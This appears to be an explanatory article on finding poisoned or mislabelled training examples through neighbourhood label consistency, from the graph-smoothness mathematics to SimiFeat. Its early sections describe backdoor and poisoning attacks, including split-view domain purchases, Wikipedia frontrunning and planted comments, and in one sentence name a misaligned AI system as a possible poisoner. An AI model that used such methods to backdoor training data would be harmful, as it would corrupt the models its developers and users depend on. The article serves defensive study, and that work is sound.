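# Detecting poisoned or mislabelled training examples through neighbourhood label consistency

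## Wrong labels, poisoned data and the idea of asking the neighbours

A neighbourhood label check looks for bad examples in machine-learning training data. For each example, it finds the most similar other examples in the dataset and counts how many have a different label. If an image is labelled "cat" and its twenty closest matches are all labelled "dog", it probably shows a dog, or at least deserves a second look. The check assumes that similar things usually belong to the same class. This assumption comes from semi-supervised learning, which trains models on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Researchers have used such checks to find accidental errors for decades. Detecting deliberate corruption is harder because attackers can learn how the check works and evade it.

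### Where labels come from

A labelled training example pairs an input, such as a photograph or an email, with a label giving the answer the model should learn for it, such as "deer" or "spam". Training adjusts the model until its answers match most of the labels, so a photograph of a truck labelled "deer" pushes the model slightly towards calling trucks deer.

Model builders often get their labels from somebody else. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, describe two common sources of labels, crowd workers and an existing "teacher" model that labels data for a new one. Collections of images scraped from the web may involve no annotator. Software finds an image on a page, extracts a description from the page's HTML and stores it as the caption. The category under which a website files a page can also serve as a label. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023)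 point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that nobody can check billions of such samples by hand.

Some of these labels are wrong by accident, and examples that carry them are *mislabelled*. Brodley and Friedl (1999), in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, give three causes. Experts can disagree about labels that need judgement, as when doctors rank the severity of a disease. Data-entry mistakes also produce wrong labels. Finally, the annotator may lack the information to label an example correctly, for example because nobody could run the test that would settle a diagnosis.

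### Errors made on purpose

A *poisoned* example is one that an attacker placed or altered to change what the trained model does. Modern neural networks cope well with a lot of random label noise, but Carlini and colleagues cite deliberate attacks that succeeded by corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data.

The simplest poisoning attack is a label flip. For example, an attacker might change the label on a photograph of a truck to "deer" without altering the photograph. Enough flips of this kind make the model worse at recognising trucks.

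A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the *trigger*. Typically, the attacker adds a small patch to some photographs of trucks and relabels those photographs "deer". The trained model then classifies any truck with the patch as a deer, but it still classifies ordinary trucks correctly, so its owner notices nothing. An attacker can also plant a backdoor by flipping labels alone, as in FLIP, an attack that Dey and Islam study.

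With a *clean-label* poison, the label looks correct to a person and the harm comes from small changes to the input. A well-known example is Nightshade, a tool artists use against companies that scrape their work. According to Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, a newspaper explainer, Nightshade alters images in ways the eye cannot see, and models trained on them come to confuse a dog with a cat. A reviewer who sees a picture of a dog captioned "dog" passes it. Such examples are also hard to catch with any check that looks for wrong labels, because their labels are right.

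The damage an attacker can do depends on which parts of the process they can change. A dishonest crowd worker can change labels but not the images. Someone who publishes web pages can add whole examples, choosing both the image and the caption. The owner of a website that hosts an image already in a dataset can alter that image, while its caption stays fixed. An attacker may also influence the model that measures similarity, for instance by poisoning the web data used to train it.

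Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, lists who might attempt the most serious attacks: an outsider such as a foreign power with advanced hacking skills, an employee of an AI company, a misaligned AI system, or some combination. An insider could plausibly have several of these attackers' capabilities at once.

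### Whether attackers can get poison into real datasets

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can modify the training set. Carlini and colleagues investigated how an attacker could do this to a real web-scale dataset and found two cheap ways.

Carlini and colleagues call one attack *split-view poisoning*. A dataset such as LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million image addresses with captions. Anyone training on it downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the list came out, when some of the domains have expired. An attacker can buy one of these domains and serve a different image from the old address, so the downloader pairs the new image with the old caption. The researchers estimated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images.

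They then bought some expired domains, served only error messages from them, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. To see whether the attack would work, they replaced 1,000 images in a local copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained an image-and-text model on the result. The attack made the model give a chosen image the intended wrong label 60% of the time, even though the attacker had no control over the captions.

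The other method, *frontrunning*, exploits the timing of snapshots, the copies of Wikipedia that its operators release at regular intervals and that many language datasets use. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before then keeps the vandalised text. The snapshot software worked through articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. Roughly 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From these two figures, and without making any edits to test the attack, they estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in a snapshot, though they acknowledged that edit limits and bans would probably keep the real figure lower.

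They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the expired-domain trick on two image datasets, and found none.

Six of the datasets examined now publish cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that no longer match if a file changes at all. A downloader that checks the hashes defeats the expired-domain attack but also discards a lot of harmless data, because resizing or re-encoding an image is enough to break the match. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the warning came without hashes.

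Wikipedia's snapshots have changed too, apparently for unrelated reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records a decision to introduce a new export system and drop the mid-month snapshot. The discussion is about the stability of the files and doesn't mention poisoning. The old system still produces the articles file. For the database tables, a reply in Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem* confirms that they are exported once a month, on the 1st. An attacker therefore has fewer chances each year but can still know the date in advance.

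Deliberately bad data has turned up in real collections. Some website owners who object to AI crawlers run "tarpits", which trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages, and a service called Poison Fountain gives crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many language-model datasets, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a finished training dataset. One page is very unlikely to matter. The paper's filter test is more worrying, because code from Poison Fountain passed a public curation pipeline 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for real source code, even though about two thirds of the samples contained fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic. The filters check a document's form but do not test whether its content is correct.

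An attacker may be able to poison training data by posting in public comment sections, without owning a website. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) detected comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl. In simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13% of all pages, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of documents in Dolma 3, a modern training corpus. Earlier work found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a language model. Graf and colleagues estimated that to get that many into the final dataset, an attacker would have to comment on between 100,000 and a million pages, which software could do. They posted nothing on live sites, so their estimate doesn't account for comments that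 moderators and spam filters would have caught.

Poisoned data can also keep affecting a model after further training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned 0.1% of the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Three of the four attacks they tested still had a measurable effect after the later stages.

Hashes and records of origin address only part of the problem. A hash shows that a picture is the one the dataset's maintainers saw, but it may already have been poisoned by then. Forethought wants AI companies to keep a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training. This would make it hard to add data secretly, but somebody would still have to tell the good data from the bad. For the open web, Carlini and colleagues raise the possibility of trusting an image and its caption only if the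 same pairing appears on many different websites, but leave the details to others. A neighbourhood check applies a looser version of this idea, accepting agreement from similar examples where identical ones do not exist.

### Asking the neighbours

Comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor way to find similar examples, since two photographs of the same dog from different angles may have few pixels in common. An *encoder* is a model that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. One of the encoders that Dey and Islam use, a version of the public image model DINOv2, produces 384 numbers for each picture. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 384-dimensional *feature space*, and the nearest neighbours of an example are the points closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the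 same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

The check then needs only a count. Write $\tilde{y}_i$ for the label that example $i$ carries, right or wrong, and $N_k(i)$ for its $k$ nearest neighbours, leaving out the example itself. The *disagreement score* is

$$d(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[\tilde{y}_j \neq \tilde{y}_i],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. With $k = 20$, an example whose label differs from those of 14 neighbours scores 0.7. A *label audit* scores every example for suspicion in this or some other way, then deletes or reviews the ones with the worst scores. Dey and Islam, for instance, test a rule that deletes everything above 0.5, meaning that most of the neighbours disagree.

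These audits derive from a filter that Wilson published in 1972. According to Brodley and Friedl, Wilson used the three nearest neighbours of each example to predict its label and kept only the examples whose labels matched the prediction.

An audit can mistakenly discard a good example or keep a bad one. Four measures describe how often these errors occur.

- Recall is the share of the bad examples that the audit flags.
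- Precision is the share of the flagged examples that really are bad.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is the average precision as the audit lowers its threshold and recall climbs from 0 to 1; guessing gives roughly the share of bad examples in the data.

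When bad examples are rare, an audit can have an excellent AUROC and still delete mostly good data, because AUROC does not depend on how rare the bad examples are. Suppose that 1,500 of 50,000 labels are wrong, or 3%, and that an audit flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. It catches 1,200 bad examples but also flags 2,425 good ones, so its precision is only 33%.

Researchers evaluate the trained model separately, because none of the four measures describes it. They use the *attack success rate*, which is the share of attack attempts that make the model behave as the attacker wants, together with the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

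### Five premises

Getting from "the neighbours disagree with this label" to "delete this example and the model will be safer" takes five premises.

1. Neighbours share true labels. Brodley and Friedl warn that a genuine exception can look exactly like an error, so an unusual but correctly labelled animal may be the first thing an audit throws out.
2. Similarity does not depend on the labels under suspicion. If the encoder learned from the corrupted labels, it may have placed the trucks labelled "deer" in among the real deer, where they look perfectly at home.
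3. Bad labels are a minority in each neighbourhood. It is not enough for them to be rare overall. Take 25 near-identical photographs of one truck, all with the label "deer". In a dataset of 50,000 they make up 0.05%, yet with $k = 20$ each of them finds twenty neighbours that agree with it and scores zero.
4. The attacker cannot redraw the neighbourhoods. Accidents do not arrange themselves to fool an audit, but somebody who can add examples, alter inputs or influence the encoder may be able to choose what ends up next to what.
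5. Deleting the flagged examples makes the trained model safer. Every deletion risks losing good data, and the poison that the audit misses may be enough for the attack to work anyway.

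## Label smoothness on a similarity graph

Semi-supervised learning depends on the first of the five premises, that neighbours share true labels. To fill in missing labels, researchers in that field needed a way to measure how well a set of labels fits the similarities between examples. An audit can apply the same measure to a full set of labels and look for the ones that fit badly.

### Measuring the fit

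A *similarity graph* has one node for each example and links between similar examples. Each pair of examples $i$ and $j$ has a weight $w_{ij}$, which is larger for more similar pairs and zero if the two aren't linked. One way to build the graph is to link each example to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The mathematics below requires symmetric weights, $w_{ij} = w_{ji}$, but nearest-neighbour lists don't guarantee them, because an outlier's nearest neighbours can each have $k$ other examples closer to them. A simple fix is to link two examples if either is on the other's list.

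Write $f_i = +1$ if example $i$ has the label "cat" and $f_i = -1$ if it has the label "dog". *Label smoothness* is the property that linked examples carry the same label. (It has nothing to do with "label smoothing", a training technique that softens target labels.) The smoothness energy adds up the violations:

$$E(f) = \sum_{\text{links } (i,j)} w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2.$$

A link between two cats adds nothing, while a link between a cat and a dog adds four times its weight.

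Suppose a graph contains eight photographs, four of cats (A1 to A4) and four of dogs (B1 to B4). Every pair within a group has a link of weight 1, and one more link of weight 1 joins A4 to B1, perhaps because both photographs show the same sofa. With correct labels, only the A4–B1 link joins different labels, so the energy is 4. If A2 is relabelled as a dog, its three links to the other cats each add 4, and the energy rises to 16.

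The mislabelled example, A2, has the highest disagreement score, 3/3, because all three of its neighbours carry a different label. A1 and A3 each score 1/3 because A2 is their only neighbour with a different label. A4 is correctly labelled but scores 2/4 because its label differs from those of A2 and B1.

A matrix called the *graph Laplacian* connects the energy to these scores. Let $W$ be the table of weights, let $D_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$ be the total weight of the links at example $i$, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of these totals. The Laplacian is $L = D - W$. Multiplying it by the labels compares each example with its neighbours,

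$$(Lf)_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j),$$

and the energy is $E(f) = f^\top L f$. When all labels are $+1$ or $-1$, the product $f_i (Lf)_i$ is twice the weight of the links on which $i$ disagrees with its neighbours. Dividing it by $2D_i$ therefore gives the disagreement score $d(i)$, with each neighbour counted according to its weight. For A2 the sum is $6/(2 \times 3) = 1$.

Flipping the label of example $i$ changes the energy by $4D_i(1 - 2d(i))$, which is negative exactly when $d(i)$ is above one half. The rule "delete everything above 0.5" therefore selects the examples whose labels would lower the energy if flipped. Flipping A2 back lowers the energy by 12, while flipping A4 leaves it unchanged because A4's neighbours are evenly split between the two labels.

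### Filling in missing labels

Now suppose that most of the labels are missing. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, proposed to hold the known labels fixed and choose the missing values that minimise the energy. They allowed a missing value to be any real number, because finding the best assignment of whole labels is generally intractable with more than two classes. At the minimum, a small change to any missing value makes no difference to the energy, so $\sum_j w_{ij}(f_i - f_j) = 0$ for each unlabelled example. Rearranging gives

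$$f_i = \frac{1}{D_i}\sum_j w_{ij} f_j.$$

Each unlabelled example takes the weighted average of its neighbours, many of which may themselves be unlabelled. Mathematicians call a function with this property *harmonic*. If the subscripts $l$ and $u$ stand for the labelled and unlabelled examples, the whole solution is

$$f_u = (D_{uu} - W_{uu})^{-1} W_{ul} f_l.$$

In the eight-photograph graph, suppose that only A1 (cat) and B4 (dog) have labels. The solution gives 0.75 to A2 and A3, 0.5 to A4, −0.75 to B2 and B3, and −0.5 to B1. The value for A4 is the average of its neighbours' values: $(1 + 0.75 + 0.75 - 0.5)/4 = 0.5$. With only two labels, the signs of the values sort the other six photographs correctly.

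A random walk gives the same numbers. The walk starts at an unlabelled example, follows links chosen with probability proportional to their weights, and stops at the first labelled example it reaches. The value $f_i$ is the probability that a walk from example $i$ stops at a cat minus the probability that it stops at a dog. A walk from A4 ends at the cat 75% of the time.

Because the walk can take many steps, labels spread far through the data. Zhu and colleagues tried the method on two interlocking spirals, each with one labelled point, and the labels spread along the spirals. A simple nearest-neighbour vote fails on this data because the closest labelled point is often on the wrong spiral.

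The long reach of labels also spreads mistakes. If a third label is added to the example, wrongly marking A2 as a dog, A3 scores about −0.07 and A4 about −0.2, so both cats are classified as dogs. The labels of A1 and A2 cancel, and the weak influence of the dogs across the A4–B1 link decides the result.

In *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2019) attacked a two-class task from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. The training set had 50,000 images, of which 50 were labelled. Flipping two well-chosen labels raised the error rate to around 50%, no better than guessing.

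To counter such attacks, Franci, Cordy and colleagues suggest checking the labels that would do the most harm if they were wrong (*Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers*, 2022). They estimate a label's influence from its direct links to unlabelled examples, ignoring longer paths to save computation. In their experiments, correcting a third of the poisoned labels, chosen by influence, halved the damage. Influence is a different criterion from disagreement, since a label can have a large influence and still look normal.

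### Letting the graph overrule a label

Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that holding labels fixed makes sense only if the labels are correct. For doubtful labels, they suggested attaching an extra node, which they called a "dongle", to each labelled example and moving the label onto it. The example can then take a value between its given label and the values of its neighbours.

Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues (2003), in *Learning with Local and Global Consistency*, built this freedom into the method now known as *label spreading*. Let $y_i$ be the given label, or zero if there is none, and let $S_{ij} = w_{ij}/\sqrt{D_i D_j}$, a rescaling that keeps the process stable. Starting from the given labels, repeat

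$$f \leftarrow \alpha S f + (1-\alpha)\,y$$

until the values settle. At each round an example takes a share $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, from its neighbours and the rest from its own given label. The limit is $f^* = (1-\alpha)(I - \alpha S)^{-1} y$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With more than two classes, the method computes a score for each class and picks the highest.

These values minimise a sum of two costs:

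$$\sum_{\text{links }(i,j)} w_{ij}\left(\frac{f_i}{\sqrt{D_i}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{D_j}}\right)^2 + \mu \sum_i (f_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+\mu}.$$

The left-hand sum is the smoothness energy, adjusted for how many links each example has. The right-hand sum penalises departures from the given labels, and $\mu$ sets the weight of that penalty. When a given label disagrees strongly enough with the labels of its neighbours, changing it gives a lower total than keeping it.

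Zhou and colleagues also applied label spreading to a complete set of labels, some of them wrong. They trained an ordinary classifier on two interlocking crescents of points and used its predicted labels for all the points as $y$. Label spreading corrected the points that the classifier had put in the wrong crescent. This is close to an audit, except that the method corrects labels without reporting which ones it changed.

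The results depend strongly on $\alpha$. Up to the rescaling, label spreading is a random walk that continues with probability $\alpha$ at each step and returns the given label at the point where it stops. The walk takes $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ steps on average, which is 1 step for $\alpha = 0.5$, 9 for 0.9 and 99 for 0.99. The results below are for the eight photographs when all of them are labelled and A2's label is wrong. A positive value means cat.

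| Example | Given label | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.9$ | $\alpha = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A3 | cat | +0.66 | +0.19 | −0.16 |
| A2 | dog (wrong) | −0.20 | +0.03 | −0.18 |
| A4 | cat | +0.56 | +0.08 | −0.21 |
| B1 | dog | −0.83 | −0.56 | −0.31 |
| B2, B3, B4 | dog | −0.93 | −0.61 | −0.29 |

At 0.5 the wrong label remains. At 0.9 the method corrects it and gets all eight photographs right, but by a narrow margin. At 0.99 every photograph is labelled a dog, because such long walks cross between the groups many times and end up sampling the whole dataset, which now has five dog labels and three cat labels. Zhou and colleagues used 0.99 in their experiments, but on graphs with thousands of examples and few labels, where a label has to spread further to be useful.

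### Hiding one label at a time

A method for filling in missing labels can also be used to audit existing ones. The audit hides the label of one example, predicts it from all the others, and compares the prediction with the hidden label, then restores the label before moving on to the next example. A label that differs from its prediction is suspect.

In the harmonic method, if every other example has a fixed label, the random walk from the hidden example stops after one step. The prediction is then the weighted average of the neighbours' labels, which equals the hidden label times $1 - 2d(i)$, where $d(i)$ is the disagreement score. So the prediction has the opposite sign to the hidden label exactly when $d(i)$ is above one half. The $k$-nearest-neighbour vote is therefore the one-step case of label propagation, which infers labels by repeated averaging over a graph.

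The one-step audit is Wilson's filter, which is much older than the graph methods. In *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*, Wilson (1972) broke ties between neighbours at random and deleted the outvoted examples only after checking the whole set. He then classified each new example by its single nearest neighbour among the examples that remained. If linked examples count as neighbours, the rule deletes A2 from the eight photographs, and it also deletes A4 half the time because A4's neighbours tie.

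Wilson proved how editing affects the nearest-neighbour rule as the amount of data grows without limit. Suppose that 90% of the examples around some point belong to class 1. Three neighbours drawn from there have a class 1 majority 97.2% of the time, so the edit deletes nearly all the class 2 examples and keeps nearly all the others. A single nearest neighbour then gives the best available guess, class 1, about 99.7% of the time, up from 90% before editing. In one test case, with two bell curves centred at −2 and +2, Wilson found that editing with three neighbours led to only about 10% more errors than the best possible rule.

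However, none of the labels in this theory are wrong. The classes overlap, and the edit deletes correctly labelled examples that lie on the other class's side. Wilson was trying to improve a classifier, and deleting a correctly labelled example can help with that. His results don't show how many of the deleted labels an expert would call mistakes.

Hiding an example's label takes more care when the vote uses more than one step. Zhou and colleagues give each example zero weight with itself, so that it can't reinforce its own label directly, but a walk of two steps can go out and come back. From A2, it returns 31% of the time, so a two-step vote that leaves A2's label in place would draw nearly a third of its evidence from the label it is supposed to test. In *GraphCleaner*, a system for finding wrong labels in data that already comes as a network, Li, Xiong and Hooi (2023) remove the return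 trips at every distance. They also train a detector instead of fixing in advance how much disagreement is too much. They flip some labels on purpose, imitating the confusions they expect between classes, and train the detector to recognise the results from the labels and model predictions nearby. On PubMed, a set of linked diabetes papers, they found that at least 6.91% of the examples were mislabelled or ambiguous.

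Label spreading outputs a fixed matrix times the given labels, $f^* = Py$, where $P_{ij}$ is the influence of label $j$ on example $i$. Subtracting $P_{ii}y_i$ from $f^*_i$ therefore gives the prediction with the example's own label hidden, without rerunning the method. *Identifying noisy labels with a transductive semi-supervised leave-one-out filter* (2020) uses the propagation matrix in a similar way and treats the most contradicted label as wrong. The paper recommends the filter for large datasets with very few labels and describes it as ill-suited to nearly complete labelling, which is usual in an audit.

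Taking several steps through the graph helps most when an example's immediate neighbours have no labels, or too few to trust. It also brings in evidence from outside a small cluster of bad labels. However, examples further away are less likely to belong to the same class, and a large class can outweigh a small one.

The eight photographs show the second problem. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the hidden-label prediction for A2 is +0.27, which strongly favours cat over its given label, dog. But the predictions for A4 (−0.18) and for A1 and A3 (−0.06) also contradict their given labels, which are correctly cat. Hiding a correct cat label leaves two cat labels against five dog labels, and the dog labels spread across the A4–B1 link. An audit that deleted every contradicted label would lose all four photographs of cats, including the three labelled correctly. An audit that deleted only the most contradicted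 label would correctly choose A2. The leave-one-out paper reports a related difficulty with an older filter used for comparison, which had to be carefully adapted so that it didn't pick examples of the same class.

Zhu and colleagues had already found that splitting harmonic values at the midpoint often put far too many real examples in one class. They rescaled the values until the classes had the expected sizes. This works well if the class sizes are known, but an auditor would normally have to estimate them from the labels being checked.

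### Few trusted labels and many doubtful ones

The harmonic method has a more basic weakness when labels are very scarce, and adding unlabelled examples does not fix it. Nadler, Srebro and Zhou (2009), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian*, kept the number of labels fixed and let the number of unlabelled examples grow. In two or more dimensions, the solution approaches a constant everywhere except for a narrow spike at each labelled example, where it matches the label.

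This happens because a narrow spike adds almost no energy. Suppose a solution is constant except within a small distance $r$ of a labelled point, where it climbs to the required value. The slope there is about $1/r$, so the energy per unit of volume is about $1/r^2$. The spike's volume in $m$ dimensions is proportional to $r^m$, so its total energy is proportional to $r^{m-2}$. In three or more dimensions, this shrinks to zero as the spike narrows. (Two dimensions need a differently shaped spike, but the outcome is the same.) The minimum-energy solution can therefore match every label exactly while providing no information about the unlabelled examples. Replacing the fixed labels with a penalty for departing from them does not remove the problem.

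Nadler and colleagues drew 3,000 points from two round clusters and labelled two points in each. Splitting the harmonic values at zero misclassified 45% of the points. The values still differed slightly between the clusters, so a better cut-off separated them reasonably well, but that cut-off is hard to find without knowing the size of each class.

Labelled points become so rare that a random walk passes through the entire dataset before it reaches one, so its starting point barely affects which label it reaches. The table above shows the same flattening at $\alpha = 0.99$, though there the walks were long because of the value of $\alpha$.

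*Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates* (Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe, 2020) shows how many labels Laplacian learning needs on graphs that link all points within roughly a distance $\varepsilon$. If $\beta$ is the fraction of points with labels, the method degenerates when $\beta$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon^2$ and gives sensible answers when $\beta$ is much larger. In the second case, a random walk travels at most about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\beta}$ before it reaches a labelled point. With 1% of the points labelled, that distance is around $10\varepsilon$.

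When an audit hides one label out of 50,000, $\beta$ is almost 1. The walk reaches a labelled example on its first step, so the harmonic prediction stays local and does not flatten. But that example's label may be wrong. Calder and colleagues assume that the labels are correct and vary smoothly, and an audit cannot assume either.

Having many labels helps when the errors are scattered, but not when the mislabelled examples share the same wrong label, as with the 25 truck photographs labelled "deer". In that case the energy is no more reliable than the disagreement scores. In the example, relabelling all four cats as dogs lowers the energy from 4, its value with correct labels, to zero.

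## When disagreement reveals an honest mistake

When errors are accidental, two of the five premises often hold: neighbours share true labels, and bad labels are a minority in each neighbourhood. An annotator who carelessly mislabels a photograph rarely makes the same mistake on every similar one. However, a faulty labelling rule can cause the same mistake across many similar examples.

### How often neighbours share a class

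*Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2022) quantifies the assumption that neighbouring examples share a true class. A dataset has $(k, \delta_k)$ *label clusterability* if an example and its $k$ nearest neighbours all belong to the same true class with probability at least $1-\delta_k$. Failures occur because some examples are ambiguous whatever the encoder, and because an imperfect encoder places examples of different classes close together. The failure rate $\delta_k$ grows with $k$ because the additional neighbours are further away.

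They measured clusterability on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as "deer" and "truck", and CIFAR-100 has a hundred. Their encoders included CLIP, a public model trained on captioned images. With CLIP and ten neighbours, 64% of the examples in CIFAR-10 had a neighbourhood that belonged entirely to one class, compared with only 20% in CIFAR-100.

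These figures look worse than they are, because the definition requires every neighbour to match, while a vote needs only a majority. If mismatches were independent, 20% of neighbourhoods would be unanimous when about 85% of neighbours matched. Real mismatches probably cluster near class boundaries, so some examples have much worse neighbourhoods than average.

The vote also depends on how errors arise. Zhu, Dong and Liu assume that an example and its neighbours run the same risk of each kind of labelling error, and that the errors occur independently. Under these assumptions, if eleven neighbouring photographs all show deer, their labels are as informative as eleven independent annotations of a single photograph.

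### What a vote can achieve

Suppose that there are two classes, that ten neighbours all share the example's true class, and that each label is wrong independently with probability $e$. The probability that six or more neighbours have wrong labels is

$$\sum_{m=6}^{10} \binom{10}{m} e^m (1-e)^{10-m}.$$

This is about 0.6% when 20% of labels are wrong and 16.6% when 40% are. Five-against-five ties are more common, at 2.6% and 20.1%.

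An audit that flags an example when at least six of its ten neighbours have a different label would have recall and precision of around 97% at 20% noise. At 40% noise, its recall would drop to 63% and its precision to 72%.

Asking more neighbours helps as long as they belong to the right class. At 40% noise, the chance of a wrong majority is about 13% with 20 neighbours and 6% with 50. But a larger neighbourhood is less likely to be pure. Zhu, Dong and Liu combine the two effects in a lower bound on the probability of a correct vote:

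$$(1-\delta_k) \times P(\text{most of the } k+1 \text{ labels are right}).$$

The vote counts the example's own label along with its neighbours' labels, and the calculation uses the highest noise rate found anywhere in the data. If that rate is 40%, increasing the number of neighbours from 5 to 20 raises the probability of a correct majority from 54% to 83%. But if $\delta_5$ is 0.2, the 20-neighbour vote gives a worse bound whenever $\delta_{20}$ exceeds about 0.47.

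Scattered errors are easier to outvote when there are more classes. If 60% of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong and the errors spread evenly, the right class gets 40% of the labels in a neighbourhood and each wrong class gets under 7%. But if annotators confuse deer only with horses, all the errors go to one wrong class and the two-class figures apply again.

### SimiFeat: from a vote to a ranking

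SimiFeat, the detector that Zhu, Dong and Liu built on these assumptions, does not train on the labels it checks. It takes features from an existing encoder and calculates each class's share of the labels in a neighbourhood. The voting version flags an example if its label isn't the most common one in the neighbourhood, breaking ties at random. To make the result more stable, SimiFeat repeats the check 21 times with small random alterations to the images and flags an example only if it fails more than half of the checks.

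A vote does not take into account how narrowly a label lost, so SimiFeat also has a version that ranks examples. Zhu, Dong and Liu use three examples to show how the obvious score, the share of the neighbourhood that supports the given label, can go wrong. In the version of their example below, all three photographs show cats, and only the second is mislabelled.

| Photograph | Share of cat, dog, horse labels nearby | Given label | Share supporting the label | Cosine score |
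|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.00 | cat | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.00 | dog (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | cat | 0.34 | 0.59 |

Ranked by plain share, photograph 3 looks the most suspicious, although "cat" is the most common label around it. SimiFeat instead uses the cosine similarity between the list of shares and a list that gives everything to the label in question. This amounts to dividing the label's share by the length of the whole list, $\hat{y}_j / \lVert \hat{y} \rVert$, which makes allowance for neighbourhoods where the votes are spread thinly. Photograph 2 now has the lowest score. (The example simplifies a little. SimiFeat ranks the examples of each given label separately, so it would compare photograph 2 only with others labelled "dog".)

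The ranking still needs a cut-off. If an audit knew that 15% of the 5,000 images labelled "deer" were wrong, it could delete the 750 with the lowest scores. Bayes' rule gives the share of "deer" labels that are right:

$$P(\text{deer} \mid \text{label deer}) = \frac{P(\text{label deer} \mid \text{deer})\,P(\text{deer})}{P(\text{label deer})}.$$

The denominator comes from counting labels. The other two quantities concern true classes, which nobody has recorded.

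### Estimating the noise without correct labels

SimiFeat estimates label error rates using HOC, a method based on "high-order consensus" that Zhu, Song and Liu (2021) describe in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*. HOC measures how often neighbouring labels agree across the whole dataset. Suppose two classes are equally common and have the same error rate, and neighbours always share a true class. Two neighbours then have the same label 68% of the time if 20% of labels are wrong, but only 52% of the time, barely better than chance, if 40% are wrong. HOC can therefore work out the error rate from the agreement rate before anyone has identified a single wrong label.

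In general the classes may differ in size and in error rate. Let $p$ be the true share of class 1, $e_1$ the probability that an example of class 1 gets label 2, and $e_2$ the probability of the opposite error. HOC counts how often one example, an example and its nearest neighbour, and an example and its two nearest neighbours all carry label 1:

$$P(1) = p(1-e_1) + (1-p)e_2,$$
$$P(1,1) = p(1-e_1)^2 + (1-p)e_2^2,$$
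$$P(1,1,1) = p(1-e_1)^3 + (1-p)e_2^3.$$

These equations and the corresponding ones for other combinations of labels determine the three unknowns. A second solution, with the classes swapped and most labels wrong, fits equally well, so one also has to assume that the labels are mostly right. Only the two nearest neighbours need to share the example's class, which is a much weaker requirement than a reliable vote over ten neighbours.

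The multiplication in these equations assumes that errors are independent. Suppose that 20% of labels are wrong because annotators mislabelled every example in one neighbourhood out of five. Neighbouring labels then always agree, HOC estimates that there are no errors, and the SimiFeat ranking deletes nothing.

Zhu, Dong and Liu also prove a guarantee for the ranking, stated in terms of the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Among the examples with a given label, let $N^-$ be the number of wrong labels and $N^+$ the number of right ones. If the scores cluster tightly enough around their averages, then with a certain probability

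$$F_1 \ge 1 - \frac{e^{-v}\max(N^-, N^+) + \alpha}{N^-}.$$

Here $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, $v$ describes how quickly extreme scores become rare, and $\alpha$ is an allowance that makes the guarantee more probable but weaker. The probability also rises with the gap between the average scores of right and wrong labels. The bound is much harder to use when errors are rare. If 1% of the labels are wrong, $N^+$ is 99 times $N^-$, and the bound is below zero unless $v$ exceeds about 4.6. An auditor can't check $v$ directly without knowing which labels are wrong.

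### What nearest-neighbour theory proves

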